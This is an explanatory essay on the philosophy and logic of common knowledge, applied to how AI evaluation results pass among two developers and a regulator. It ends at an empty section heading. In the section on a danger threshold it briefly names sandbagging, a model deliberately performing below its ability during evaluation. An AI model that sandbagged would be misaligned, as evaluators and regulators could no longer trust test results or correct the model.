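# Whether shared evaluation results can become common knowledge among AI developers and regulators

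## Common knowledge and the people who share evaluation results

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists call a fact common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In everyday speech, people call anything in an encyclopedia common knowledge, regardless of who has read it. The technical idea grew out of attempts to explain how people coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces it to David Hume, who argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what to expect of one another. The entry also credits David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) with the first full analysis.

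Companies that build AI now test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and rival companies and governments have reasons to want the results. A result can reach all of them without becoming common knowledge, because each may not know whether the others have seen it.

Jane Heal's *Common knowledge* (1978) illustrates common knowledge with two restaurant scenes, which Harvey Lederman's survey *Common Knowledge* (2017) quotes at its start. In the first, two people are eating together when a diner at the next table starts a loud quarrel with his companion. Both hear it, and one catches the other's eye and grimaces. In the second, one of the two drops a piece of potato, tries to retrieve it without fuss and hopes the other hasn't noticed. The other has noticed but kindly pretends not to have.

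Both people know about the quarrel and the potato, but what each knows about the other differs. The kind friend watched the rescue attempt and so knows that the clumsy one knows about the potato. The clumsy one doesn't know that his friend saw anything. Mentioning the potato would therefore change the mood at the table, whereas mentioning the quarrel would be small talk.

Heal says that the quarrel is common knowledge between the diners. Lederman reserves that term for the formal, endless definition and calls facts like the quarrel "public information", but he warns that he doesn't mean "public" in the sense that a company's disclosures are public. Because published test reports are part of the subject here, "open fact" is a safer label. A fact is open between people when it is obvious to them together, as the quarrel is to the diners, whether or not they also have common knowledge of it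 in the formal sense. Most writers start from the view that facts are open between people exactly when they are common knowledge in the formal sense, though according to Lederman few accept that view without changes.

### Levels of knowledge

Write E for some fact, and fix a group of people. The group has mutual knowledge of E when every member knows it. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lightly simplified, this is K¹(E), or level 1. The higher levels stack on top of it:

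- K²(E) holds when everyone in the group knows K¹(E), so that everyone knows that everyone knows E.
- Kᵐ(E), for any m above 1, holds when everyone in the group knows Kᵐ⁻¹(E).
- K*(E), common knowledge, holds when Kᵐ(E) holds for every m = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Level 1 alone doesn't imply that any member knows what the others know. For example, every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while each thinks that she alone knows. Only true things can be known, so K²(E) implies K¹(E), and by the same reasoning each level implies all the levels below it.

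A second way to read Kᵐ(E) is often easier to check. Level m holds exactly when every chain of the form "i knows that j knows that … knows E", with m knowers, is true. The knowers can come in any order, and the same person can appear more than once. In the potato scene, level 1 holds but level 2 fails, because "the clumsy diner knows that his friend knows" is false, even though "the friend knows that the clumsy diner knows" is true.

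Common knowledge is also relative to a group. After a private talk, two people can have common knowledge of something that a third person has never heard of.

Common belief has the same structure as common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows" throughout, but its content may be false. Lewis's analysis was about belief, and he later called his term "unfortunate" because nothing in the analysis ensures that what people share is knowledge or even true. The older literature also uses terms inconsistently in other ways. Economists often write "common knowledge" when common belief or common certainty would be enough, and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, writing in 1972, used "mutual knowledge" for the whole endless structure of common knowledge.

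### Why the levels matter: the barbecue puzzle

Even if everybody already knows E, it can matter whether everybody knows that everybody knows it. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a puzzle in 1953 that shows why, though he said it was already old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a version involving barbecue sauce.

Cathy, Mark and Jennifer have eaten spareribs. Cathy and Mark have sauce on their faces, and Jennifer doesn't. Each can see the other two faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face. He will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone with sauce on their face has wiped it off. Nobody moves at the first ring. At the second, Cathy and Mark both reach for a napkin.

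Cathy sees sauce on Mark and none on Jennifer. If her own face were clean, Mark would see two clean faces. Since the cook has just said that somebody is messy, he would conclude that it's him and wipe his face at the first ring. Mark doesn't, so Cathy concludes that her face is messy too. Mark reasons about Cathy in the same way, and they both wipe their faces at the second ring.

In this example, E is "at least one of us has sauce on their face". All three knew E before the cook announced it, because Cathy could see Mark, Mark could see Cathy, and Jennifer could see both. Yet without the announcement, Cathy and Mark would never have moved. If the cook had only rung his bell, Cathy would have learned nothing from Mark's stillness at the first ring, because Mark would have had no reason to suspect himself even if he had seen only clean faces.

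The diners lacked level 2. Cathy thought her own face might be clean, in which case Mark would have seen no sauce. So she knew E, but she didn't know that Mark knew it. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, the computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990) find the same gap in a version with two muddy children, Alice and Bob. They prove more generally that with k muddy children, level k−1 holds before the announcement, but the children need level k to work out whether their own foreheads are muddy.

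They add that the father in their story would not have helped if he had taken each child aside, unseen by the others, and said that somebody was muddy. Each child already knew that, but they needed to hear it in front of each other. This matters for anyone who plans to share information through confidential briefings.

The puzzle assumes that everyone reasons quickly and correctly, and that everyone can count on the others to do so. If Cathy suspected Mark of being slow, his failure to reach for a napkin would be weak evidence about her face.

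### Who tests AI models, and who wants to know

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. An evaluation result is the reported outcome of such a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes several evaluation methods. In red-teaming, a dedicated team looks for weaknesses in a system and ways to misuse it. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with the model and without it, for instance with only an internet connection.

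Evaluation results matter most when someone has promised to act on them. The same report's glossary defines a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers particular measures once a system exceeds it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a 2025 count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Of twelve published company safety policies, nine contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development.

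Developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They usually see a result first. Regulators are the public bodies with a legal or official role in overseeing developers, including government AI safety institutes when they act for the state. Some of these institutes already cooperate on evaluation methods. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a page from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes an international network that works on the science behind evaluations. The network was founded in November 2024, and its members include Australia and Canada.

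Outside evaluators, who are neither developers nor regulators, test models or examine a developer's safety work. Some have recently become embedded evaluators, meaning that they have continuing access to a company's systems and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's, and named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. The METR team has six members, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's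 chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Anthropic says that publishing all the material relevant to safety could help malicious actors and would reveal commercially sensitive information, such as details of training and computing power. It proposes instead that evaluators see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions about it. So even when a conclusion is widely known, the evidence behind it may stay with a small number of people.

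### Two developers, a regulator and a threshold

Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and a regulator, R. A has tested its newest model and obtained result E, that the model has passed danger threshold T. "A knows E" means that the people who make A's decisions on the matter know it, and likewise for B and R. We also assume that the result is correct and that all three mean the same thing by T. Neither assumption is safe in practice. Bengio and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during an evaluation. A report that a sandbagging model had stayed below T could leave all three with a false common belief.

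For these three parties the first levels come to this:

- Level 1, K¹(E): A knows E, B knows E, and R knows E.
- Level 2, K²(E): each of the three knows that all three know E. Setting aside what each knows about its own knowledge, this adds six statements, among them "B knows that R knows E" and "A knows that B knows E".
- Level 3, K³(E): each of the three knows that level 2 holds. This adds twelve more statements, such as "B knows that A knows that B knows E".

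Even level 1 can fail. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that without visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed. B may not know either, and B has a direct use for E. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* observes that one company's safety measures are less effective if others don't adopt comparable protections. B can't judge whether its own precautions are worthwhile without some idea of what A's model can do.

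Now suppose all three know E, but by separate routes. A has filed the result with R in confidence, and B has heard about it from a former employee of A. Level 1 holds, but B doesn't know whether R knows. If R doesn't, nobody outside A can hold A to its threshold, and B may decide that extra caution would only lose it customers. If B knew that R knew, it could expect R to step in and plan for that. A, like the clumsy diner, hopes that B hasn't noticed. Statements like "B knows that R knows E" belong to level 2, and they are false here.

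Level 3 matters to B once B's choice depends on A's. Suppose each company would hold back its next model if it expected the other to do the same. Suppose also that level 2 holds, so A knows that B knows E, but A found this out quietly and B is unaware of it. As far as B can tell, A still thinks B doesn't know E, so A has no reason to expect restraint from B and will go ahead with its model. B therefore goes ahead too. If A can guess that B sees things this way, A has no reason to hold back either. Both companies go ahead when both would have held back, and the only condition missing is that B knows that A knows that B knows E.

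If an official instead reads the result aloud to people from A, B and R in the same room, those people are in the same position as Heal's diners when the quarrel broke out, and nobody needs to work through a chain of who knows what about whom.

The example leaves two questions open. Can A, B and R reach common knowledge of E, when the definition requires infinitely many levels and people have finite minds? And do they need to, or would a lower level be enough for what they want to do together? The barbecue puzzle suggests that a low level can suffice, since two messy diners need only level 2. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game, which Lederman describes, however, players confirm one another's messages over an unreliable line, and on the standard assumptions about rationality, no finite number of confirmations lets them act together.

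## Does common knowledge require infinitely many beliefs?

The usual argument for defining common knowledge with infinitely many levels of belief tries to show that no finite number is enough. In Daniel Greco's version, which Lederman retells, a professor sets her class a game. Without communicating, each student writes down the name of a US state. Each student wins $10 if they all name the same state and it isn't the one they are in, and nothing otherwise. Before handing out the paper, the professor tells the class that she grew up in Maine and that it is lovely in the fall.

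The professor's origin is now an open fact among the students, and "Maine" is the obvious thing to write. Greco then imagines that she whispers to the students one at a time instead. The first two whispers below are his, and Lederman adds the third:

- **Whisper 1.** She grew up in Maine, and she is telling nobody else. Level 1 holds, because every student knows where she is from. Level 2 fails, because each student thinks that she alone knows.
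- **Whisper 2.** She is privately telling everyone that she grew up in Maine, but only this student is hearing that everyone gets told. Level 2 now holds. Level 3 fails, because each student thinks that the others still believe they alone know.
- **Whisper 3.** She has also told everyone that she is telling everyone, but only this student is hearing this last part. Level 3 holds and level 4 fails.

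To get from level n to level n+1, the professor tells each student that everybody has heard whisper n, and falsely adds that nobody else is being told this. However many levels she adds, the students still seem to lack something they had when she spoke to the whole class. If so, an open fact is not just a fact that people mutually know at level k, whatever number k is. The professor's lie keeps the examples simple, but Lederman notes that they would work without it.

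A regulator that briefs developers one by one could tell each of them that the others know the results too, but each round of private briefings would add only one level of mutual knowledge.

### From "no finite level" to "every level"

The whispers show at most that finite levels aren't enough. To conclude that openness requires common knowledge, we also have to assume that openness depends only on what people know about the fact and about one another's knowledge. Lederman thinks we could reject this assumption. The whispers are strange, and a situation might not feel open simply because it is unfamiliar or confusing.

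Confusion can't explain every case, though. Peacocke (2002), in *Joint Attention*, describes two people on either side of a pane of glass that each mistakes for a one-way mirror. Each sees an animal off to one side and sees the other looking at it, but thinks the other can't see him. The setting is odd, but neither person has to follow a complicated speech. Both know that both know about the animal, yet it still isn't out in the open between them. So level 2 isn't enough, however we interpret the professor's later whispers.

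Lederman also raises the possibility that even common knowledge isn't enough to make a fact open between people. Suppose the students could take in infinitely many messages in a finite time, and a computer sent them the whole series of whispers at ever shorter intervals. They would end up with common knowledge that the professor is from Maine, but some readers may feel that the fact still isn't open between them. He admits that this case is hard to think about, and it's probably too remote from ordinary life to settle much.

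### An infinite checklist

If openness requires every level of belief, it is hard to explain how people talk as quickly as they do. The psychologists Clark and Marshall show why in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*.

Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that the Marx Brothers film *A Day at the Races* is playing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later sees the correction and Bob's circle, and realises that Bob has no way of knowing she has seen them. She then asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight.

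Ann knows which film is on, and she knows that Bob knows. But Bob thinks that she still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he will probably think she is asking about that film. To avoid the misunderstanding, Ann also needs to know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall describe further cases in which this isn't enough either. In the most elaborate one, Bob watches Ann notice his red circle, and Ann sees in a mirror that he is watching, but Bob doesn't realise that she has seen him. They argue that one could keep constructing such cases forever.

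The result is a paradox with four parts:

1. Ann normally tries to refer to things in a way that Bob won't misunderstand.
2. To do this, she must make sure of infinitely many conditions: that she knows, that Bob knows, that Bob knows that she knows, and so on.
3. Checking each condition takes some time, however little.
4. Ann chooses her words within a few seconds.

These can't all be true. Clark and Marshall see little hope of giving up 3 or 4, so they try to weaken 1 or 2.

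Perhaps Ann checks only the first four conditions and accepts an occasional mistake. The fourth condition is that Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows which film is on, and Clark and Marshall write that people easily lose track of anything more complex. Stopping there would work most of the time, because if the fourth condition holds, the rest very probably do too. Clark and Marshall think that people may sometimes do this, but they doubt that it is the normal method.

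Clark and Marshall also cite a study in which children described cartoons of people thinking about people thinking. At most half of the twelve-year-olds could handle relations like "Ann knows that Bob knows" when the thoughts referred back to each other, and fewer than a third could handle one more step. Yet children of six to eight seem to refer to things successfully much of the time. Clark and Marshall concede that this evidence is far from conclusive, since the studies required children to describe the nesting explicitly.

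Jane Heal, whose example of the diners introduced the idea of an open fact, had similar worries about finite minds, and Lederman counts her among the early sceptics. Herbert Clark still objected in 1996 that the endless chain would require an infinitely large mental capacity.

### How many levels can people follow?

One worry is that a finite mind can't hold infinitely many beliefs of any kind. A separate worry is that people lose track of nested beliefs after a few levels. Psychologists have tried to measure how many levels people can follow.

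Much of their work uses a method that Kinderman and colleagues introduced in 1998 in a study of 77 undergraduates. Participants hear or read a short story about several characters, then answer questions about what one character thinks another wants, believes or knows. Stiller and Dunbar used the same kind of task in *Perspective-taking and memory capacity predict social network size* (2007) and found that people's skill at reasoning about other minds helped explain the size of their innermost circle of friends.

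Lederman takes these two studies to show that people do essentially no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (2015), O'Grady and colleagues say the same line of research found a sharp drop after four levels. The two descriptions may well agree, because most of the adult studies count the participant's own attitude as a level and O'Grady and colleagues don't. Their four levels would be five on the usual count. Levels of mutual knowledge also include the knower's own attitude. At level 4, for example, Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows. This contains four attitudes, three of them nested inside Bob's own.

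O'Grady and colleagues thought flawed questions had made people look worse than they are. Of 50 questions about mental states in the older materials, 7 could not be answered from the story. Another 13 contained several short chains instead of one long one, which would have made them too easy. The team wrote four new stories, filmed them both as acted scenes and as narration, and asked 66 Edinburgh students to choose which of two follow-up clips fitted each story. The students handled at least seven levels and may have found the task easier when they watched the events than when a narrator described them.

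Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that participants can often get the right answer by following only part of the chain. For example, the correct answer to a nine-level question from an earlier study was "false". Wilson and colleagues listed the sixteen shorter chains that a participant might have followed instead, and fourteen of them also gave "false". They say that similar problems affect more than half of the questions in that study and in the one by O'Grady and colleagues.

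The researchers then wrote stories in which the characters' views differed more, so that shortcuts would more often lead to wrong answers. In an experiment with 76 people, participants got 80% of the five-level questions right on the original task but only 17% on the revised one. In a second experiment, with 74 people, the figure was 15%. It rose to 45% when the researchers offered large bonuses, encouraged people to take their time and helped them with a strategy.

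Wilson and colleagues also explain why the difficulty grows so quickly. When someone watches two people play hide-and-seek with two hiding places, there are four possible thoughts to consider at the first level, since each player may have either place in mind. The number doubles with every level, reaching 64 by the fifth, and grows faster with more players or places. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* found that its participants understood the first two levels better than the rest, and that the third seemed to need a leap of reasoning.

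The revised tasks are the better guide to deliberate reasoning because they show when people take shortcuts. As O'Grady and colleagues suspected, people may do better when living through a situation than when answering questions about one. But even success at seven levels wouldn't show that people can hold infinitely many beliefs.

### Beliefs that nobody has thought about

Requiring infinitely many beliefs is not by itself a strong objection to common knowledge, because people already have infinitely many beliefs about many things. Schiffer, whom Peacocke quotes, trusts that every philosophy don in Oxford knows that his maternal grandmother was never married to Benito Mussolini. Presumably none of them had ever thought about it. They know it tacitly, meaning that they would infer it at once from things they already believe. Lederman's example involves infinitely many beliefs, because for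 every number n above zero, he believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times.

This answers the worry about infinitely many beliefs, but it does less to answer the worry about nesting. People can see that nobody has seen Santa Claus four hundred times as easily as they can see that nobody has seen him four times, whereas nested knowledge gets harder with each level. Most of Wilson and colleagues' participants failed at level five even when asked directly. If tacit beliefs are those a person would reach when prompted, the chain probably stops early for most people.

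Peacocke raises a different objection, which concerns perception. When two parents watch their son take his first steps, they experience the openness of the scene as it happens. Peacocke takes it as certain that no finite mind perceives that the other perceives that the first perceives, and so on without end. Inferences the parents could make can't fill in the missing levels of perception, because tacit belief concerns what people would infer, whereas people perceive something only if they are in a conscious state of perceiving it.

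### Is it easier never to stop?

Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher of language, argues that an endless chain of beliefs is easier to hold than a long finite one. He suggests treating beliefs as limits on the possibilities a person leaves open, instead of as sentences stored in the mind. On this view, a person believes something if it is true in every possibility they leave open. Someone who believed a thing up to the sixth level but not the seventh would have to leave open a possibility where everything holds up to the sixth level and then fails. Stalnaker thinks drawing such a subtle distinction would strain the mind.

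The barbecue puzzle shows how an endless chain can come cheaply on this picture. Three faces, each clean or messy, make eight possible states. E, "at least one face is messy", is true in seven of them. Before the cook speaks, the levels come out as follows:

| Level | States in which it holds |
|---|---|
| K¹(E): everyone knows E | The four states with at least two messy faces, since a lone messy diner sees only clean ones |
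| K²(E): everyone knows K¹(E) | Only the state in which all three faces are messy |
| K³(E): everyone knows K²(E) | None |

After the announcement, everyone rules out the state in which all three are clean, so everyone knows E in each of the seven remaining states. Those are the only states anyone considers possible, so everyone also knows that everyone knows E, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level.

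According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if there are finitely many possible states, some finite level of mutual knowledge already amounts to common knowledge. Going up a level can only remove states from the set where the knowledge holds, and once a step removes none, no later step will. But the entry calls the assumption of finitely many states unrealistic. The model also assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know, which the experiments give us reason to doubt.

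Lederman argues that leaving possibilities open need not take effort. His beliefs allow for exactly n creatures living on other planets, where n is zero or any larger whole number, so he leaves infinitely many possibilities open without effort. Someone who has never thought about the seventh level could leave it open just as easily.

Stalnaker's argument still helps explain why the professor's whispers are so contrived. People who share an ordinary situation rarely have any reason to accept six levels and doubt the seventh, though they can have no reason to doubt the seventh and still not believe it.

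### Reasons to believe, and ideal reasoners

Lewis avoided the problem by building his chain from reasons to believe instead of actual beliefs. People can have reason to believe something without drawing the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these reasons as potential beliefs and says that an infinite chain of them is harmless. Unlike tacit beliefs, they don't depend on what a person would infer if asked, so evidence can support levels of the chain that are too complex for anyone to follow.

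However, people act on what they actually believe. At the barbecue, Cathy has reason to believe that her face is messy once Mark sits still at the first ring, but she reaches for a napkin only if she works it out. As Peacocke points out, Lewis accepted that his account doesn't give people actual knowledge at every level, because the assumptions about their rationality become more demanding and less plausible at each level. Lewis's reply allows finite people to have an infinite chain of reasons to believe, which is weaker than an infinite chain of knowledge.

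Another approach still appeals to knowledge, but to the knowledge people would have if they were ideal reasoners. On this view, a fact is open between ordinary people only if they would have common knowledge of it if they were ideal reasoners and had common knowledge that they were. Lederman says the philosopher Margaret Gilbert comes closest to stating this view outright. He also says that almost everyone who has discussed the matter at length accepts some version of it, though he has argued against it in other work.

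Gilbert's idealisation shows that a fact can be open to people with limited memories. The diners in Heal's restaurant don't have to work through the levels of knowledge, since it is enough that ideal diners in their place could. But the idealisation only describes what better reasoners would know. It doesn't establish which of those levels real diners have or whether the missing ones affect what they do.

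### Perhaps a few levels are enough

All these replies assume that the professor's whispers rule out every finite level. Lederman describes a way to resist that assumption. Suppose openness is just mutual knowledge at level 4. The natural counterexample would be a fourth whisper, which is supposed to give the students level 4 without making the fact open.

For the whisper to do this, every student must understand and believe it, and must know that all the others do too. That is difficult because the whispered sentence is about telling everyone that one has told everyone that one has told everyone. If some students get lost, or suspect that others might, then level 4 fails and the fact isn't open, as the theory predicts. Lederman thinks that this defence has considerable appeal and that philosophers have neglected it. He adds that it would be even more plausible for a higher level, such as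 7.

The results of Wilson and colleagues support the defence, since they suggest that many students would get lost. But they also raise a problem for it, because if people can barely follow a sentence with four or five nested attitudes, it is unclear how the diners in the restaurant get to level 4 so effortlessly when the quarrel breaks out.

The problem is worse with more parties. For developers A and B and regulator R, the first four levels already contain 45 separate statements about who knows what, even if we ignore what each knows about its own knowledge. Nobody is going to establish those one at a time. So a theory that stops at level 4 has to explain how those levels of knowledge arise, just as a theory with infinitely many levels does.

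### What produces the chain?

In Lederman's example, infinitely many beliefs about Santa Claus all come from a single belief, that nobody has ever seen him. He asks what the corresponding basic belief is for common knowledge, and leaves the question open.

Clark and Marshall suggest a possible answer. Ann needs evidence from which she could infer a statement like "Bob knows that I know that the film is *Monkey Business*" if it came up, but she doesn't store such statements in advance. Suppose that she and Bob had looked at the correction in the late edition together. It is hard to think of better evidence that Bob knows that she knows, and their looking at it together is equally good evidence for every other condition on the list. Lewis and Schiffer both looked for the source of the chain in situations like this one.

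## How one shared situation can supply the whole chain

In *Meaning* (1972), Schiffer imagines two people in a restaurant with a candle on the table between them. Each knows about the candle, each knows that the other knows, and it is hard to see why this would stop at any particular level. Schiffer accepted that common knowledge has infinitely many levels, but showed that a few facts about the diners are enough to generate them all. Wilby (2010), in *The simplicity of mutual knowledge*, restates Schiffer's conditions and defends a repaired version.

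### Schiffer's candle

Call the diners Sally and Andrew. Schiffer supposes that Sally has some property F and Andrew some property G. F might be the property of being Sally, conscious and open-eyed, with normal senses and reasoning, and G the same for Andrew. On his account, they have common knowledge that there is a candle if and only if there are properties F and G that meet four conditions:

1. Sally is F.
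2. Andrew is G.
3. Anyone who is F or G knows that there is a candle, that Sally is F and that Andrew is G.
4. If being F and being G are each enough for knowing some fact, whatever it is, then each is also enough for knowing that they are enough.

The list is short, and Sally could work out the levels from it herself:

- By condition 3, Sally and Andrew both know that there is a candle.
- By condition 4, Sally also knows that anyone who is G knows about the candle. She knows from condition 3 that Andrew is G, so she can infer that Andrew knows about the candle.
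- Condition 4 applies to its own results too. Being G is enough for knowing the rule "anyone who is F knows about the candle", and Sally knows that it is enough, so she can infer that Andrew knows this rule. In the same way, she can infer that Andrew knows that she is F. If she can count on him to put the two together, she can infer that Andrew knows that she knows about the candle.

Andrew can reason in the same way about Sally, and each further level takes one more round.

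Schiffer calls this regress harmless. He argues partly that the higher levels can be tacit, like the Oxford dons' knowledge about Mussolini. He adds that it doesn't matter if Sally would have to be "convinced" or "brought to see" that she is entitled to one of the longer claims. A friend who talked her through the fifth level would only be helping her reason from what she already knew about the candle and Andrew.

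An infinite regress is a problem when someone has to finish it before doing anything else. Clark and Marshall's Ann would have this problem if she had to check an endless list of conditions before mentioning the film. Sally doesn't have it, because she can know the lower levels without knowing the higher ones.

Wilby points out that "normal" is too vague for Schiffer's purposes. He and Bill Clinton are both normal people, but they have no common knowledge of anything, since Clinton has probably never heard of him. Schiffer's account can go wrong even when two normal people have a candle between them. Suppose that Sally can see everything Andrew sees by looking in a mirror behind his back, and that Andrew doesn't know about the mirror. A waiter approaches with the bill. Both of them see him, but Andrew has no idea that Sally can. Being normal was enough for each of them to know about the waiter,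 but it wasn't enough for Andrew to know that it was enough, so Condition 4 fails for the waiter. Because the condition covers every fact, Schiffer's account implies that Sally and Andrew don't have common knowledge of the candle either, which is absurd.

Wilby's remedy is to make the properties more specific. The relevant ones are that the two are sitting in this restaurant, facing each other with a candle between them, with their senses working, and responding to what is in front of them. These facts explain what they know about the candle, while other facts explain what they know about the waiter. So the chain has to come from a particular situation, described in some detail, and not just from the kind of people in it.

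### Lewis's conditions

Lewis had already started from the situation itself in *Convention*, three years before Schiffer's book. His conditions are easier to apply to a group of any size, so we can apply them to developers A and B and regulator R. E is still the result that A's newest model has passed threshold T. The basis, M, is the meeting at which an official reads E aloud to all three.

In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, E is common knowledge if M obtains and the following conditions hold:

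- **L1.** Everyone in the group knows M.
- **L2.** Anyone who knows M also knows that everyone knows M.
- **L3.** Anyone who knows M can infer E from it.
- **Shared standards of inference.** If someone can infer a conclusion from M, and can also infer that everyone knows M, then she can infer that everyone knows the conclusion.

Lewis's own wording for the last condition was that people share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information". The levels now follow line by line:

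1. A, B and R each know that the meeting is taking place, by L1.
2. Each of them can infer E from the meeting, by L3, so each knows E. This is level 1.
3. Each of them knows that all three know about the meeting, by L2.
4. Each can infer E from the meeting and knows that all three know about the meeting. By shared standards, each knows that all three know E. This is level 2.
5. "All three know E" is therefore another conclusion that each of them can infer from the meeting.
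6. Shared standards apply to this conclusion just as they applied to E. So each knows that all three know that all three know E. This is level 3.

For level 4, we repeat the last step with "all three know that all three know E" as the conclusion. We can reach any higher level the same way, so every level follows from one meeting.

The derivation also shows how common knowledge can fail. Suppose B believes the result, but R isn't sure that B does, because B might attribute it to a faulty test. L1, L2 and L3 all hold, and all three parties know E. But line 4 fails, because R doesn't know that B knows E. So the parties don't even have level 2, although they were all in the room and heard the same words.

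The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argue that formal versions like this one lose part of Lewis's idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the loss concerns what Lewis called indication. M indicates E to someone if having reason to believe M would *thereby* give her reason to believe E. In a model built from possible states of the world, L3 becomes Kᵢ(M) ⊆ Kᵢ(E), which means that person i knows E in every state where she knows M. The formula doesn't require that she knows E *because* of M.

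The difference matters if, for example, B's people agree to meet R only when a former employee of A has already told them the result. Then in every state where B knows that the meeting is taking place, B knows E, and the formula for L3 holds for B even if the official never mentions the result. But R would learn nothing from such a meeting about whether B knew the result.

Cubitt and Sugden therefore abandon possible states and write rules for indication directly. Their most important rule is, in effect, that B can follow R's reasoning. Suppose the meeting indicates to B that R has reason to believe the meeting is taking place, and B has reason to believe that the meeting indicates E to R. Then the meeting indicates to B that R has reason to believe E. From rules of this kind they derive reasons to believe E at every level, which ideal reasoners would turn into beliefs.

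Giacomo Sillari replied in 2005 that models based on possible states can still work if they also list what each person is aware of. In his version, someone actually believes something when she has reason to believe it and it is on her list. This separates beliefs from reasons to believe, which is part of what Cubitt and Sugden wanted. Whichever formalism one prefers, Cubitt and Sugden are right that, in practice, for a meeting to make a result common knowledge, it must be how the people attending know the result, or at least give them sufficient reason to believe it. It isn't enough that they all know it.

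### Public events and fixed points

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave a more compact account in 1976, as part of a proof that people who start from the same probabilities can't knowingly disagree. It relies on what the economist Paul Milgrom later called a public event. M is a public event if

M = K¹(M).

In words, M occurs in exactly those states in which everyone knows that it occurs. It can't happen behind anybody's back.

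The whole chain follows by substitution. Since K¹(M) is the same event as M, everyone knows K¹(M) whenever everyone knows M. So K²(M) is also the same event as M, and so are K³(M) and every later level. A public event is therefore common knowledge whenever it occurs. Aumann showed that any event E, public or not, is common knowledge exactly when some public event that guarantees E occurs.

Suppose the cook at the barbecue always speaks up when at least one face is messy, and all the diners know this and can hear him. Then "at least one face is messy" is a public event, because everyone knows it whenever it is true.

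Aumann's method also shows why "at least one face is messy" isn't common knowledge without the announcement. Cathy can't rule out that only Mark is messy, and if that were so, Mark couldn't rule out that everyone is clean. These two doubts form a chain from the true state to one in which nobody is messy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a state "reachable" if a chain like this leads to it. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every reachable state.

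The formula's simplicity depends on assuming that people have common knowledge of how the others get their information, as Aumann himself pointed out. The model builds this in because each state includes a description of what everyone would know in that state. The diners, for instance, all know who can see whose face. Lewis's account is more useful for checking a real arrangement because it lists what people must be able to infer about each other as separate conditions, L2 and shared standards. We can then ask whether B has any way to tell that R received a report, whereas modeling the report as a public event would assume that B does.

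The logician Jon Barwise compared three ways to define common knowledge in *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988). One is the endless chain of levels. Another is a definition that refers to itself, an idea that he took from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Take the case of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown and says "I'm sorry. It was my fault." On Harman's view, the waiter and the guest are then in a setting in which they have both heard the apology and both know that they are in this very setting. Barwise made this precise. Common knowledge of E is a state of affairs C such that

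C = K¹(E and C).

C holds exactly when everyone knows that E and C both hold. Mathematicians call C a fixed point because putting C into the right-hand side of the formula gives C back. Suppose that C holds. Then everyone knows E, which is level 1. Everyone also knows C, and C implies level 1, so everyone can infer that everyone knows E. This is level 2, and repeating the step gives the remaining levels. An impossible state of affairs would also satisfy the formula, since nobody can know that it holds, so the definition picks out the fixed point that holds in the most states.

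The third approach in Barwise's comparison is the shared environment. In the version in Lederman's survey, a situation M obtains, and M entails both E and that everyone knows M. Lederman explains this through "the scene" that two diners both take in. The scene includes the quarrel at the next table and the fact that both diners are paying attention to it, but it may not include the colour of the waiters' shoes. Lewis's account is similar, but it requires only that the situation give people reason to believe E, not that it guarantee E.

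Barwise held that no two of the three approaches are equivalent, though most people had assumed otherwise. He thought the fixed point was the best analysis of what people ordinarily mean by common knowledge, and that the shared environment helped explain how they use it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof that the fixed point and the endless chain are equivalent under the usual assumptions about knowledge. The proof assumes that someone who knows each of infinitely many facts also knows that all of them are true together. Real people can fail to make that step, so two people might have every level of the chain without knowing that they have them all. The fixed point requires them to know this too. Barwise thought the assumptions behind such proofs were false for knowledge, but less implausible for merely having information, at least in finite situations.

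The shared environment is the most practical of the three definitions for anyone who wants to create common knowledge. An organiser can arrange a meeting, but can't directly give people the fixed point or the infinitely many beliefs that the other two definitions describe.

### Can a finite base explain what people share?

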